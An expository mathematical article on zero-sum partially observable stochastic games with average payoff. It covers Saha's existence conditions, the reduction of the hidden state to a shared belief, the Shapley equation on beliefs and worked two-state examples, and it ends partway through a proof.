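# Zero-sum partially observable stochastic games with average payoff: existence of the value and of optimal strategies

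## The game, what the players know, and what a long-run value means

A zero-sum partially observable stochastic game models a long contest between two players over a randomly changing system that neither can see. At every stage the players act simultaneously, and player 2 pays player 1 an amount that depends on their actions and the system's hidden state. The system then changes, in a way the actions may influence, and both players receive the same imperfect signal about its new state. With average payoff, the players care only about the average payment per stage over a very long time, not how soon payments arrive. Two firms competing for market share would fit the model if each gained only what the other lost and neither could measure demand directly.

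The main question is whether the game has a value, a single payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. It always does if the number of stages is fixed and the sets of states, actions and observations are finite. Over an unlimited horizon, some quite small games have no value. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff* (Saha, 2014) sets out conditions meant to guarantee that the value and a pair of optimal strategies exist.

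### From one-shot games to Shapley's model

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number gives both players' payoffs. Suppose each player has two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If player 1 settles on one action and player 2 anticipates it, player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 does better with a mixed action, meaning a lottery over actions. If player 1 chooses the first action with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 2/3 whichever action player 2 takes. Player 2 can use the same lottery to keep the expected payment at 2/3. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that, when players can use mixed actions in a finite zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest to which player 2 can hold player 1.

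In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied games that change from stage to stage. Each of finitely many states has its own payoff table, and the two players' actions determine both the current payment and the probabilities of the next state. A player must therefore weigh a good payment now against a bad position later. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, play in Shapley's version has a positive probability of ending at every stage, whatever the players do. The expected total payoff is therefore finite. Every such game has a value, and both players have stationary optimal strategies, in which the mixed action depends only on the current state.

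If play continues after each stage with constant probability α, a payoff k stages ahead is weighted by αᵏ, which amounts to discounting. Hoffman and Karp's *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) dropped the chance of ending, so payoffs in the distant future were no longer negligible. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, credits them with proving that a value and stationary optimal strategies exist in irreducible games, where play eventually stays in the same set of states and keeps visiting all of them, whatever stationary strategies the players use. Outside that class, much depends on exactly what the players are trying to maximise.

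### The game with a hidden state

In Saha's game, x is the state, u is player 1's action, v is player 2's action, y is the observation and c(x,u,v) is the payoff.

1. Chance draws the initial state x₀ from a starting distribution b₀. Both players know b₀ and neither learns x₀.
2. The players choose u₀ and v₀ simultaneously and independently, by lottery if they like.
3. Player 1 earns c(x₀,u₀,v₀) from player 2. Neither sees the amount.
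4. Chance draws the next state x₁ and a public observation y₁ together, with probabilities that depend on x₀, u₀ and v₀. Both players see y₁ and the two actions, but not x₁.
5. The players choose again, now with y₁ in hand, and so on without end.

Players do not see the payoff in this model, although people usually notice what they earn. A visible payoff would be one more signal about the state, so a modeller who wants it can include it in y.

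Both players have perfect recall. Before acting at stage n, each knows the full record y₀, u₀, v₀, y₁, …, uₙ₋₁, vₙ₋₁, yₙ of observations and both players' actions, where y₀ is a fixed dummy entry. Each sees the action drawn from the opponent's lottery but not the lottery itself. Much of the theory depends on the two players having the same record. Because they also start from the same distribution, they always agree on how likely each hidden state is, so a shared probability distribution can later stand in for the state. Private observations break this agreement and need separate treatment.

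Saha allows any Polish spaces of states and observations, including finite sets and the real line. The action sets are compact, and the payoff is bounded and continuous. A more restrictive assumption is that the joint law of the next state and observation has a strictly positive, continuous density relative to fixed reference measures. In a finite game, this means that every state and every observation can come next, whatever the current state and actions. The assumption rules out absorbing states, which play can never leave and on which many of the subject's best-known examples depend.

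Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, study the same information structure with finite sets and call this a hidden stochastic game. If the signal reveals the new state, the game reduces to Shapley's. If only one signal is possible, the game is blind, and during play the players learn only which actions they took.

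### Strategies, values and optimality

A strategy π¹ for player 1 assigns a mixed action to every stage and every possible record, and may also depend on b₀. A strategy π² does the same for player 2. Player 1 could instead draw a complete deterministic plan at random before play begins. Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that, by Kuhn's theorem, the two ways of randomising produce the same probabilities over courses of play.

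Let J(π¹,π²) be the long-run payoff, however it is measured, when player 1 uses strategy π¹ and player 2 uses π². The lower value is sup inf J, where player 1 chooses π¹ first and player 2 then chooses the most damaging reply. It is the most that player 1 can guarantee, either exactly or to within an arbitrarily small amount. The upper value is inf sup J, where player 2 chooses first. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, because choosing second, with knowledge of the opponent's strategy, cannot hurt. The game has a value when the two are equal.

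Saha calls π¹ optimal if it yields at least the upper value against every π². If such a strategy exists, the lower and upper values are equal, so the game has a value. Similarly, π² is optimal if it holds the payoff to at most the lower value against every π¹. A pair of optimal strategies forms a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

A game can have a value without having optimal strategies. *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one active player, who receives no signals about the state. Play starts in a bad state. Each time the player waits there, the system moves to a good state with probability 1/2, and then stays there. Stopping fixes the payoff forever at 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Waiting n stages before stopping earns 1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the value is 1. No strategy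 attains it, because the state may still be bad whenever the player stops, and never stopping earns nothing. The player has only ε-optimal strategies, which earn within ε of the value for any chosen ε > 0. The example depends on absorbing states, which Saha's positive density assumption excludes.

### Four measures of the long run

Write cₖ for the payoff at stage k. Saha's players care about

lim inf (as n → ∞) of (1/n) · E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁],

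the liminf of expected averages. The liminf of a bounded sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and the limsup is the highest. The definition needs one or the other because averages may never settle.

*Limits of some weighted Cesaro averages* (2016) gives a stream of payoffs whose long-run value depends on how it is measured. The stream starts with a single 1, then has two −1s, four 1s, eight −1s and so on, so each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined. After 3, 15 or 63 payoffs the average is exactly −1/3. After 7 it is 3/7, after 31 it is 11/31, and these peaks approach 1/3. So the liminf is −1/3 and the limsup is 1/3. The normalised discounted sum, (1−α) times the sum of αᵏcₖ, stays within 0.01 of zero once α is close to 1, although it also keeps oscillating.

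Discounting does not always smooth out the oscillation in a stream of payoffs. *Examples Concerning Abelian and Cesaro Limits* (2013) gives a stream of alternating blocks of 0s and 1s whose lengths are the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Its averages and its normalised discounted sums both keep returning close to 0 and close to 1.

Gimbert and colleagues work with the expected limsup of averages, where one first takes the limsup along each course of play and only then the expectation. The order matters. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start whether the players get the doubling stream or its negative. The expected payoff at every stage is 0, so the liminf of expected averages is 0. Yet on either side of the coin the averages climb back towards 1/3 infinitely often, and the expected limsup is 1/3. For bounded payoffs the possible measures always line up in one order, by Fatou's lemma:

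E[lim inf of averages] ≤ lim inf E[averages] ≤ lim sup E[averages] ≤ E[lim sup of averages].

This distinction determines which theorems apply. Gimbert and colleagues proved that a game with finitely many actions, in which both players see the actions and a common signal, has a value for every payoff that is a bounded Borel function of the infinite course of play. This class includes practically any function one could write down, such as the limsup of averages. Saha's criterion, the liminf of expected averages, falls outside it. In the coin example, each of the two streams alone scores −1/3 under this criterion, but their even mixture scores 0. If the criterion were the expectation of a function of the play, the mixture would also score −1/3.

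A third approach avoids infinite play. Let Vₙ be the value of the game in which the average of the first n payoffs counts, and let V_α be the value of the discounted game. If Vₙ and (1−α)V_α tend to a common limit as n grows and α tends to 1, that limit is the asymptotic value. It approximates the values of long games well, but the players in each game know its exact length. Laraki and Sorin point out in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that good play may depend heavily on that knowledge.

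A number γ is the uniform value if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy for each player and a horizon N such that, in every game of n ≥ N stages, player 1's strategy guarantees an expected average payoff of at least γ − ε against every strategy of player 2, and player 2's strategy keeps it to at most γ + ε against every strategy of player 1. The strategies do not depend on n, and N does not depend on the opponent's strategy.

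Saha's criterion is looser for both players. Player 1's average must eventually stay near or above γ, but how long that takes may depend on what player 2 does. Player 2 need only bring the average down to about γ at infinitely many horizons, and may do badly at infinitely many others. If a game has a uniform value, it therefore also has a value under Saha's criterion and an asymptotic value, and all three are equal. The converse can fail. Gimbert and colleagues note that in some finite games with public signals the n-stage values never converge, even though their theorem shows that those games have an expected-limsup value.

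### When both players see the state

With finitely many states and actions, and with the state in view, none of these differences matters in the end. The starting point is Shapley's equation for the normalised discounted value w(x) = (1−α)V_α(x):

w(x) = val [ (1−α) c(x,u,v) + α Σ p(x′|x,u,v) w(x′) ].

Here p(x′|x,u,v) is the probability that the next state is x′, the sum runs over x′, and val is the minimax value of the one-stage game in brackets. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions w shrinks the distance between them to at most α times what it was, so the equation has exactly one solution. A player who uses an optimal mixed action of the bracketed game at each state is playing a stationary optimal strategy.

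Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that w(x) converges as α tends to 1, and that Vₙ converges to the same limit. In Renault's account, the values and the optimal mixed actions for each α satisfy a finite list of polynomial inequalities. It follows that near α = 1 each w(x) is a power series in (1−α)^(1/M) for some whole number M, and such a function cannot oscillate forever. Fractional powers do occur, as in Renault's example of a game with one non-absorbing state. The payoff is 0 and play continues as long as both players keep to their first action. If exactly one of them switches, the payoff is 1 forever, and if both switch at once, it is 0 forever. The normalised value of this game is 1/(1+√(1−α)), which is about 0.91 at α = 0.99 and increases to 1 as α tends to 1.

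Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that all these games also have a uniform value. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, shows why that took so much longer. At each stage, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 chooses whether to stop. While player 1 continues, the payoff is 1 on right and 0 on left. Once player 1 stops, the payoff stays fixed forever, at 1 if player 2 chose left at that stage and at 0 if right. Every Vₙ equals 1/2, and player 2 can secure 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at each stage. Player 1 cannot uniformly guarantee anything above 0 with a strategy that depends only on the state and the date.

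In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a rule that works. Player 1 keeps a running count m of rights minus lefts and stops with probability 1/(m+M+1)², where M is a fixed whole number. When player 2 has mostly played right, player 1 has been receiving high payoffs and rarely stops. Many lefts make stopping both more attractive and more likely. Over T stages, the rule guarantees player 1 an average payoff of at least M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2T). With M = 9, this bound is 0.45 − 4.5/T. A larger M can bring the guarantee as close to 1/2 as one likes, but over more stages.

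Mertens and Neyman's general strategy is similar. At each stage player 1 plays optimally for a discounted game, but keeps revising the discount factor, usually becoming more patient after good payoffs and less patient after poor ones. According to Neyman, the same strategies are nearly optimal for all sufficiently long horizons, for all sufficiently patient discounting, and for the liminf of average payoffs. Gimbert and colleagues add that the uniform value also equals the expected-limsup value.

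Neither argument works unchanged when the state is hidden. The revision rule uses each payoff as it arrives, but the players no longer see payoffs. They can use the payoff they expect given their common record instead, but this replaces the finite set of states with a continuum of probability distributions over them, and the 1976 algebraic argument needs a finite list of inequalities.

### A two-state example

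The later sections test the theory on one small game. Each player has two actions, and the system has two states. These are the payments from player 2 to player 1:

| | Both choose first action | Both choose second action | Actions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After each stage the state switches with probability 0.2, whatever the players do. In the blind version the players receive no signal. In the noisy version they receive, before choosing again, a public signal that matches the new state with probability 0.8. Every state and every possible signal can follow any stage, so both versions meet Saha's positivity assumption.

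If the players could see the state, they could treat each stage as a separate game, because their actions do not affect how the state switches. State 1 is the one-shot game from the start of this section, with value 2/3, and state 2 is the same game with the actions relabelled. The long-run value would therefore be 2/3 by all four measures.

Now take a single stage in which neither player sees the state and both think the two states equally likely. Matching on either action gives an expected payoff of 1.5, so an even lottery is optimal for both players and the value is 3/4. Player 1 does better here than when both players see the state, because a player 2 who sees it chooses the action with the matching payoff of 2 only a third of the time. When neither sees it, both actions have the same expected matching payoff, so player 2 has no reason to favor either.

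## Replacing the hidden state by a shared belief

Shapley's equation needs a state that both players can see. The standard reduction therefore replaces the hidden state x with the players' common belief, the probability distribution of x given b₀ and everything both have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Åström (1965) with the version for a single decision-maker. Adding a second player makes the reduction little harder as long as both players see the same things.

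### The filter

Take finite sets first. Let p(x′,y|x,u,v) be the probability that the next state is x′ and the next observation y, given state x and actions u and v. Suppose both players hold the belief b, so that b(x) is the probability of state x. They choose u and v and then see y. The probability that the state moved from x to x′ and that y appeared is b(x)p(x′,y|x,u,v). Summing over x gives the joint probability of x′ and y, and dividing by the total probability of y gives the new belief:

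b′(x′) = Σₓ b(x) p(x′,y|x,u,v) / Σₓ Σ_z b(x) p(z,y|x,u,v).

This rule is the filter, and F(b,u,v,y) will denote the belief it produces.

Chatterjee and colleagues write the filter with matrices. For each u, v and y, let P(u,v,y) be the matrix with p(x′,y|x,u,v) in row x and column x′. If b is a row vector, the numerator is bP(u,v,y), and the denominator is the sum of that vector's entries. The division can wait until the end, so the belief after n stages is the vector

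b₀ P(u₀,v₀,y₁) P(u₁,v₁,y₂) ⋯ P(uₙ₋₁,vₙ₋₁,yₙ),

rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. Before rescaling, they add up to the probability of seeing y₁, …, yₙ when the players take those actions.

The strategies do not appear in this formula, although an opponent's action might seem to be a clue to the state. The probability of a course of play is a product of the transition probabilities p and the probabilities with which the two strategies pick each action. The strategy factors depend only on the record, so they are the same for every sequence of hidden states that fits the record, and they cancel in Bayes' rule. Player 1 can therefore compute the belief without knowing player 2's strategy. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, contrast this with repeated games of incomplete information, where beliefs depend on the players' strategies.

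With real-valued observations, any single y usually has probability zero, and the elementary form of Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Saha's density removes the problem. The joint law of x′ and y is φ(x,u,v,x′,y)λ(dx′)η(dy), where λ and η are the reference measures on states and observations, and the filter becomes

F(b,u,v,y)(dx′) = [∫ b(dx) φ(x,u,v,x′,y)] λ(dx′) / ∫∫ b(dx) φ(x,u,v,z,y) λ(dz).

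The denominator is never zero because φ is strictly positive. *A further remark on dynamic programming for partially observed Markov processes* (Borkar and Budhiraja, 2004) uses the same formula for one controller, and Saha's game only adds the action v.

### Beliefs in the noisy example

In the two-state example the actions do not affect the state or the signal, so there is one update matrix per signal. With a probability of 0.8 for staying put and 0.8 for a correct signal, these are the joint probabilities of the next state and a signal for state 1:

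| | Next state 1 | Next state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| From state 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Let b now be the probability of state 1, starting at 0.5. After a signal for state 1, the unscaled vector is (0.40, 0.10), so the new belief is 0.8. A second signal for state 1 gives (0.544, 0.064), and the belief rises to about 0.895. If the second signal is for state 2, the vector is (0.136, 0.256) and the belief falls to about 0.347.

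One contrary signal more than undoes an earlier one, because the state may have switched in between and older evidence therefore counts for less. The latest signal always determines which side of 0.5 the belief is on. A player certain of state 2 would move to exactly 0.5 after a signal for state 1, and anyone less certain would end above it. An unbroken run of signals for state 1 pushes the belief towards about 0.925 but never beyond.

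In the blind version, the belief moves deterministically from b to 0.2 + 0.6b. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40% at each stage, so a belief that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.74, then 0.644, and so on.

### The belief game

The belief game is a stochastic game whose state is b. When the players choose u and v at belief b, player 1 earns the mean of c under b,

c̃(b,u,v) = ∫ c(x,u,v) b(dx).

The next belief is random only because the observation is. Let m(y|b,u,v) be the denominator of the filter, which is the probability of y, or its density with respect to η. The transition law q of beliefs is the distribution of F(b,u,v,y) when y follows m. Equivalently, for any bounded measurable function g of beliefs, the expected value of g at the next belief is

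∫ g(b′) q(db′|b,u,v) = ∫ g(F(b,u,v,y)) m(y|b,u,v) η(dy).

From belief 0.8 in the noisy example, the next belief is 0.895 with probability 0.608 and 0.347 with probability 0.392. Its mean is 0.68, the probability of state 1 after one more chance to switch and before any signal. In general, observations spread the belief out without changing its mean, which is determined by the current belief and the transition probabilities.

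In the example, the stage payoff is 1 + b if both players choose their first action, 2 − b if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. The one-stage game has value (1+b)(2−b)/3. This is 0.72 at b = 0.8, compared with 3/4 at b = 1/2 and 2/3 when the state is known.

### Why the two games are equivalent

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) requires a lossless reduction to preserve the payoff of every pair of strategies and to match up the equilibria of the original and reduced games. The belief game meets both requirements. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the finite version of the result to Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, and Saha uses the result on general spaces. Let Xₙ, Uₙ, Vₙ and Yₙ be the state, the two players' actions and the observation at stage n, let Iₙ be the record before the players act, and let Bₙ be the belief computed from Iₙ.

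1. Payoffs agree on average. Given the record Iₙ, the players draw Uₙ and Vₙ from lotteries that depend on nothing else. The draws therefore carry no news about Xₙ, whose distribution given Iₙ, Uₙ and Vₙ is still Bₙ. The conditional expected payoff is c̃(Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ), and averaging over records gives E[c(Xₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ)] = E[c̃(Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ)].
2. Beliefs move as the belief game prescribes. Given Iₙ, Uₙ and Vₙ, the next observation follows m(·|Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ), and then Bₙ₊₁ = F(Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ,Yₙ₊₁). Nothing in the record matters for the next belief except Bₙ and the two actions just taken.
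3. Strategies are the same objects. In both games a strategy assigns a lottery over actions to each record. By steps 1 and 2, every pair (π¹,π²) has the same expected payoff at every stage in both games.

The long-run payoff J(π¹,π²) is therefore the same function in both games, so its sup inf and inf sup are also the same. If one game has a value, the other has the same value, and a strategy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other.

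By Step 2, the beliefs form a controlled Markov process, in which the current belief and actions determine the distribution of the next belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) points out that the sequence of beliefs need not itself be Markov, because a controller may choose actions based on older parts of the record.

The argument covers every criterion built from expected stage payoffs, including n-stage averages, discounted sums, Saha's liminf of expected averages and the uniform value. It does not cover the expected limsup of averages. Suppose a fair coin permanently fixes the hidden state at +1 or −1, and neither player ever learns which. Only player 1 acts, choosing u = 1 or u = −1 at each stage, and the stage payoff is u times the state. In the belief game, every stage payoff is 0. In the original game, player 1 can play 1 and −1 in alternating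 blocks of factorial lengths. The realised averages then have limsup 1 in either state, so the expected limsup is 1.

In the belief game of Novikov's *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024), the players see the belief but not the raw observation behind it, and two different observations can lead to the same belief. Hiding the observations does not change the value. Suppose player 1 ignores them and player 2 does not. Player 2 can switch to a strategy that, after each sequence of beliefs and actions, averages the lotteries the original strategy would have used over all the observations that fit. The probabilities of every sequence of beliefs and actions stay the same, and so do the payoffs. Player 2 therefore gains nothing from seeing the observations, and by symmetry neither does player 1. Outside zero-sum games the observations can matter, because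 players with partly common interests may use them to coordinate, as Renault and Ziliotto note.

### What the proof relies on

The proof uses a common starting distribution, public observations and actions that both players see. Each of these can fail.

If the players start from different distributions, the same record leads them to different beliefs. In the noisy example, let player 1 start at 0.5 and player 2 at 0.9. After one signal for state 1, they are at 0.8 and about 0.92. No single belief can then serve as the state. The players also disagree about the expected payoff of each stage, so by their own estimates the game is no longer zero-sum. The disagreement may fade. Kara and Yüksel bound how fast a filter with a wrong start approaches the correct one, using how much the transition probabilities and the signal probabilities overlap across states. For the noisy example, the bound is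 (1−0.4)(2−0.4) = 0.96, so the expected gap shrinks by at least 4% per stage. In the stage computed above, it shrinks much faster, from 0.4 to about 0.12.

If observations are private, the strategies no longer cancel. Suppose only player 1 sees the signals in the noisy example. Player 1's action reveals the signal if player 1 always plays the first action after a signal for state 1 and the second after a signal for state 2, but it reveals nothing if player 1 mixes in the same way after both. What player 2 should believe therefore depends on which strategy player 2 thinks player 1 is using. One proposed fix is for both players to commit publicly to their strategies, which restores a public belief, but according to *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* the equilibria of the resulting game do not correspond to those of the original. The general theory has to track beliefs about beliefs.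 Coulomb sets out that theory in *Games with a Recursive Structure*, based on a lecture by Jean-François Mertens.

Hidden actions can prevent the players from sharing a belief only if they affect the state or the observations. In the noisy example they affect neither, so the players could hide their actions and still share a belief. Suppose instead that player 1's second action also swaps the two states. After taking that action at belief 0.8, player 1 knows that the probability of state 1 has dropped to 0.2 before the usual random switch, but a player 2 who cannot see the action has to guess whether the states were swapped. For this reason Sorin, in *Symmetric Incomplete Information Games as Stochastic Games*, requires the public signal to include the moves.

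### From two states to a continuum

The reduction makes the state visible but greatly enlarges the set of states. A belief is a number between 0 and 1 when there are two hidden states, a point in a triangle when there are three, and a probability distribution on the line when the hidden state is a real number. The finite-state theorems of Bewley and Kohlberg and of Mertens and Neyman therefore do not apply directly.

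The number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of stages, even though only finitely many beliefs can follow any given one. In the noisy example, if play starts at belief 0.5, a signal for state 1 always puts the belief above 0.5 and a signal for state 2 always puts it below. Different beliefs also stay different after the same signal. Each sequence of n signals therefore leads to a different belief, so there are 2ⁿ possible beliefs after n stages, or more than a million after 20.

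Sorin describes a class of games where the belief game does become small. The hidden state never changes, and the public signal is a fixed function of the state and the actions. Every informative signal then rules out at least one state for good, so only finitely many beliefs can arise. In one example there are three equally likely states, L, M and R. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and these are the payoffs to player 1:

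| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | L: 0, M: 0, R: 0 | L: 0, M: −2, R: 0 |
| Bottom | L: 0, M: 2, R: −4 | L: 4, M: 0, R: −2 |

Bottom reveals nothing about the state, and its average payoff is −2/3 against Left and 2/3 against Right. Top against Left reveals whether the state is R. If it is, the rest of the game is worth 0. If not, L and M are equally likely, and the rest is worth 1, since Bottom now earns 1 against Left and 2 against Right. Top against Left is therefore worth 2/3 in the long run, and a similar calculation gives −2/3 for Top against Right. Once player 1 has chosen Top, the long-run payoff is fixed, just as when player 1 stops in the Big Match. The belief game is the Big Match with 1 and 0 replaced by 2/3 and −2/3, and its value is 0. Kohlberg and Zamir proved in 1974 that every zero-sum game in this class has a value.

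Saha's positivity assumption rules out this kind of simplification, because no observation ever eliminates a state.

### Continuity of the belief transition law

When there are infinitely many beliefs, the proof requires that nearby beliefs and actions lead to similar distributions of the next belief. The usual requirement is that q be weakly continuous (the weak Feller property), meaning that for every bounded continuous function g of beliefs, the expected value of g at the next belief depends continuously on b, u and v. Here two beliefs are close if bounded continuous functions of the hidden state have similar averages under both.

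The later steps use weak continuity of the belief transitions in two places. The first is Shapley's equation on the belief space, where the payoff of the one-stage game includes the expected discounted value at the next belief. If that term is continuous in the actions and the action sets are compact, the one-stage game has a value and both players have optimal mixed actions. The value is also continuous in the belief b, so the equation can be solved among continuous functions, as Novikov does for finite games. The second is the limit as the discount factor α tends to 1. The optimal mixed actions depend on α, and the proof has to pass to their limit inside the same expectation. The relative value functions that appear there may be unbounded, in which case weak continuity alone is not enough.

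Replacing the hidden state by a shared belief can make the transition law discontinuous, as a small example shows. The hidden state x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. Player 1 picks a number u in [0, 1] and loses u, and both players then see y = u·x. Any positive u reveals the state. At u = 0 the observation is always 0 and the belief stays at 1/2. As u shrinks to 0, the two possible observations merge, so the law of y changes continuously in the weak sense, but the law of the next belief jumps at u = 0. If player 1 benefits from knowing the state, the best u would be positive but as small as possible, so no optimal u exists.

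This problem cannot arise in finite games. The filter may be discontinuous at beliefs where some observation y has probability zero, but the weight m(y|b,u,v) tends to zero as b approaches such a belief, and g is bounded, so the sum over y remains continuous.

In *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014) proved for one controller on general spaces that q is weakly continuous if the hidden state's transition law is weakly continuous and the observation law is continuous in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Their counterexample shows that it is not enough for the probability of each event to converge separately. Kara and Yüksel list an alternative condition: the transition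 law is continuous in total variation and the observation law does not depend on the action.

Saha uses weak continuity without proving it, but it follows from the density assumption. Take beliefs bₖ tending to b and actions uₖ and vₖ tending to u and v. The joint density of the next state and observation is ∫ bₖ(dx) φ(x,uₖ,vₖ,x′,y). Since φ is bounded and continuous, this converges at every pair (x′,y). By Scheffé's lemma, these probability densities then converge in total variation. *Weak Feller Property of Non-linear Filters* (2018) uses the lemma in the same way for one controller. The probabilities of the observations therefore converge, and so do the updated beliefs, apart from a set of observations whose probability tends to zero. Hence the expected value of any bounded continuous g converges.

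Requiring q itself to be continuous in total variation would be too strong. In the noisy example, the next belief is about 0.895 or 0.347 from belief 0.80, and about 0.897 or 0.353 from belief 0.81. These values are close, but the two laws have no possible belief in common, so they are as far apart in total variation as they can be.

With one controller, beliefs can be avoided. Yüksel (2023), in *Another Look at Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, takes the state to be the current hidden state together with the entire history of observations and actions, and lets the controller use only the observable part. This larger process is Markov by construction. Yüksel's existence results then need only weak continuity of the transition and observation laws and conditions related to the fading of a wrong starting belief.

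One motive for weaker conditions is that the standard ones exclude the fully observed problem, the easiest case, when the transition law is only weakly continuous. In that problem the observation is the state itself, y = x, and the observation law is not continuous in total variation because two distinct point masses are at the maximum distance however close their locations. But the beliefs after each observation are point masses, and their law is still weakly continuous, so the standard conditions are sufficient but not necessary for this continuity.

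## Solving the discounted game on beliefs

Once both players know the belief b, Shapley's 1953 method applies with b in place of the state. Because beliefs form a continuum, the finite-state proof is not enough. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves the finite case and lists what a larger state space also requires. The one-stage game at each state must have a value, that value must vary regularly enough with the state to go back into the equation, and the players must be able to combine their choices at separate states into a proper strategy. The belief game meets all three requirements.

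### The Shapley equation on beliefs

Let V_α(b) be the value of the game that starts at belief b and pays player 1 the expected sum of αᵏcₖ. This sum, which Saha also uses, leaves out the factor 1−α, so a payoff of 1 at every stage is worth 1/(1−α) in total. If the players use mixed actions μ and ν, let c̃(b,μ,ν) and q(·|b,μ,ν) be the averages of the stage payoff and of the belief transition law over the two lotteries. The Shapley equation is

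V_α(b) = max_μ min_ν [ c̃(b,μ,ν) + α ∫ V_α(b′) q(db′|b,μ,ν) ],

and it also holds with min_ν max_μ in front. The first term in the brackets is the payoff the players expect today. The second is the discounted value of tomorrow's belief, averaged over the observations that may arrive.

According to Saha's theorem, the discounted game has a value, V_α is the only bounded solution of the equation, and a player who uses an optimal mixed action of the bracketed game at every belief plays the whole game optimally. Saha relies on *Zero-sum stochastic games with partial information* (Ghosh, McDonald and Sinha, 2004), which studies a game on a Borel state space, such as a finite set or the real line, where neither player knows the state and both act on an observation process. The paper turns this game into an equivalent one with complete information and proves that it has a value and that both players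 have optimal strategies. *Partially observable semi-markov games with discounted payoff* (Ghosh and Goswami, 2006) proves that a saddle point exists when the time between stages is also random.

### Why each one-stage game has a value

Replace V_α on the right-hand side by any bounded continuous function f of beliefs, and fix b. The players then face an ordinary one-stage game with payoff

L(u,v) = c̃(b,u,v) + α ∫ f(b′) q(db′|b,u,v).

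L is continuous in u and v because c is bounded and continuous and q is weakly continuous.

If the action sets are finite, this game has a value by von Neumann's theorem. If they are compact but infinite, like the interval [0, 1], we can choose a finite grid of actions for each player, so fine that moving any action to the nearest grid point changes L by at most ε, whatever the opponent does. The game on the two grids is finite, so it has a value m. Player 1's optimal lottery on the grid earns at least m − ε against every action of player 2, on or off the grid, and player 2's optimal lottery on the grid keeps player 1's payoff to at most m + ε. The upper and lower values of the full game therefore differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, they are equal. The lotteries on a compact set also form a compact set, so each player has an optimal lottery, not just nearly optimal ones.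 Nowak's *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces* uses the minimax theorems of Ky Fan and Sion, which give the equality directly.

Without compactness, the game may have no value. For example, suppose each player names a whole number and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Whatever lottery player 1 uses, player 2 can name a number that is higher with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so player 1 can guarantee nothing better than −1. By the same reasoning, player 2 can guarantee nothing better than losing 1, so this game has no value.

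### Why the equation has exactly one solution

Let Tf(b) be the value of the one-stage game at b built from f. Tf is bounded. It is also continuous, because a small change in b changes L only slightly, uniformly over all pairs of actions, and the value of a game cannot change by more than the largest change in its payoffs. T therefore maps bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions, and the Shapley equation is TV = V.

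Sorin's proof uses two properties of T. If f ≤ g at every belief, then Tf ≤ Tg, because raising payoffs cannot lower a value. Adding a constant t to f adds αt to every payoff in every one-stage game, and so adds αt to Tf. If f and g differ by at most D, then f ≤ g + D, so Tf ≤ Tg + αD. Exchanging f and g gives Tg ≤ Tf + αD, so Tf and Tg differ by at most αD. Since α < 1, T is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. There is no other bounded solution, even a discontinuous one, since two solutions at distance D would also be at distance at most αD, which forces D = 0.

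Applying T repeatedly, from any starting function, converges to the solution. Starting from 0, n applications give the value of the discounted game cut off after n stages. If payoffs are at most C in absolute value, the error is at most αⁿC/(1−α). With α = 0.9 and C = 2, this bound is about 0.10 after 50 applications and 0.0005 after 100. With α = 0.99, it is still 73 after 100 applications, so the contraction argument does not directly help with long-run averages, where α tends to 1.

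### From optimal mixed actions to optimal strategies

Let V be the fixed point of T, and let μ*(b) be an optimal mixed action for player 1 in the one-stage game built from V at belief b. Suppose player 1 uses μ*(Bₙ) at every stage n. Whatever lottery player 2 uses after the record Iₙ,

E[ c̃(Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ) + αV(Bₙ₊₁) | Iₙ ] ≥ V(Bₙ).

Multiply by αⁿ, take expectations and add up the stages from 0 to N−1. Nearly all the terms in V cancel, which leaves

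E[ Σ αⁿ c̃(Bₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ) ] ≥ V(b₀) − αᴺ E[V(B_N)].

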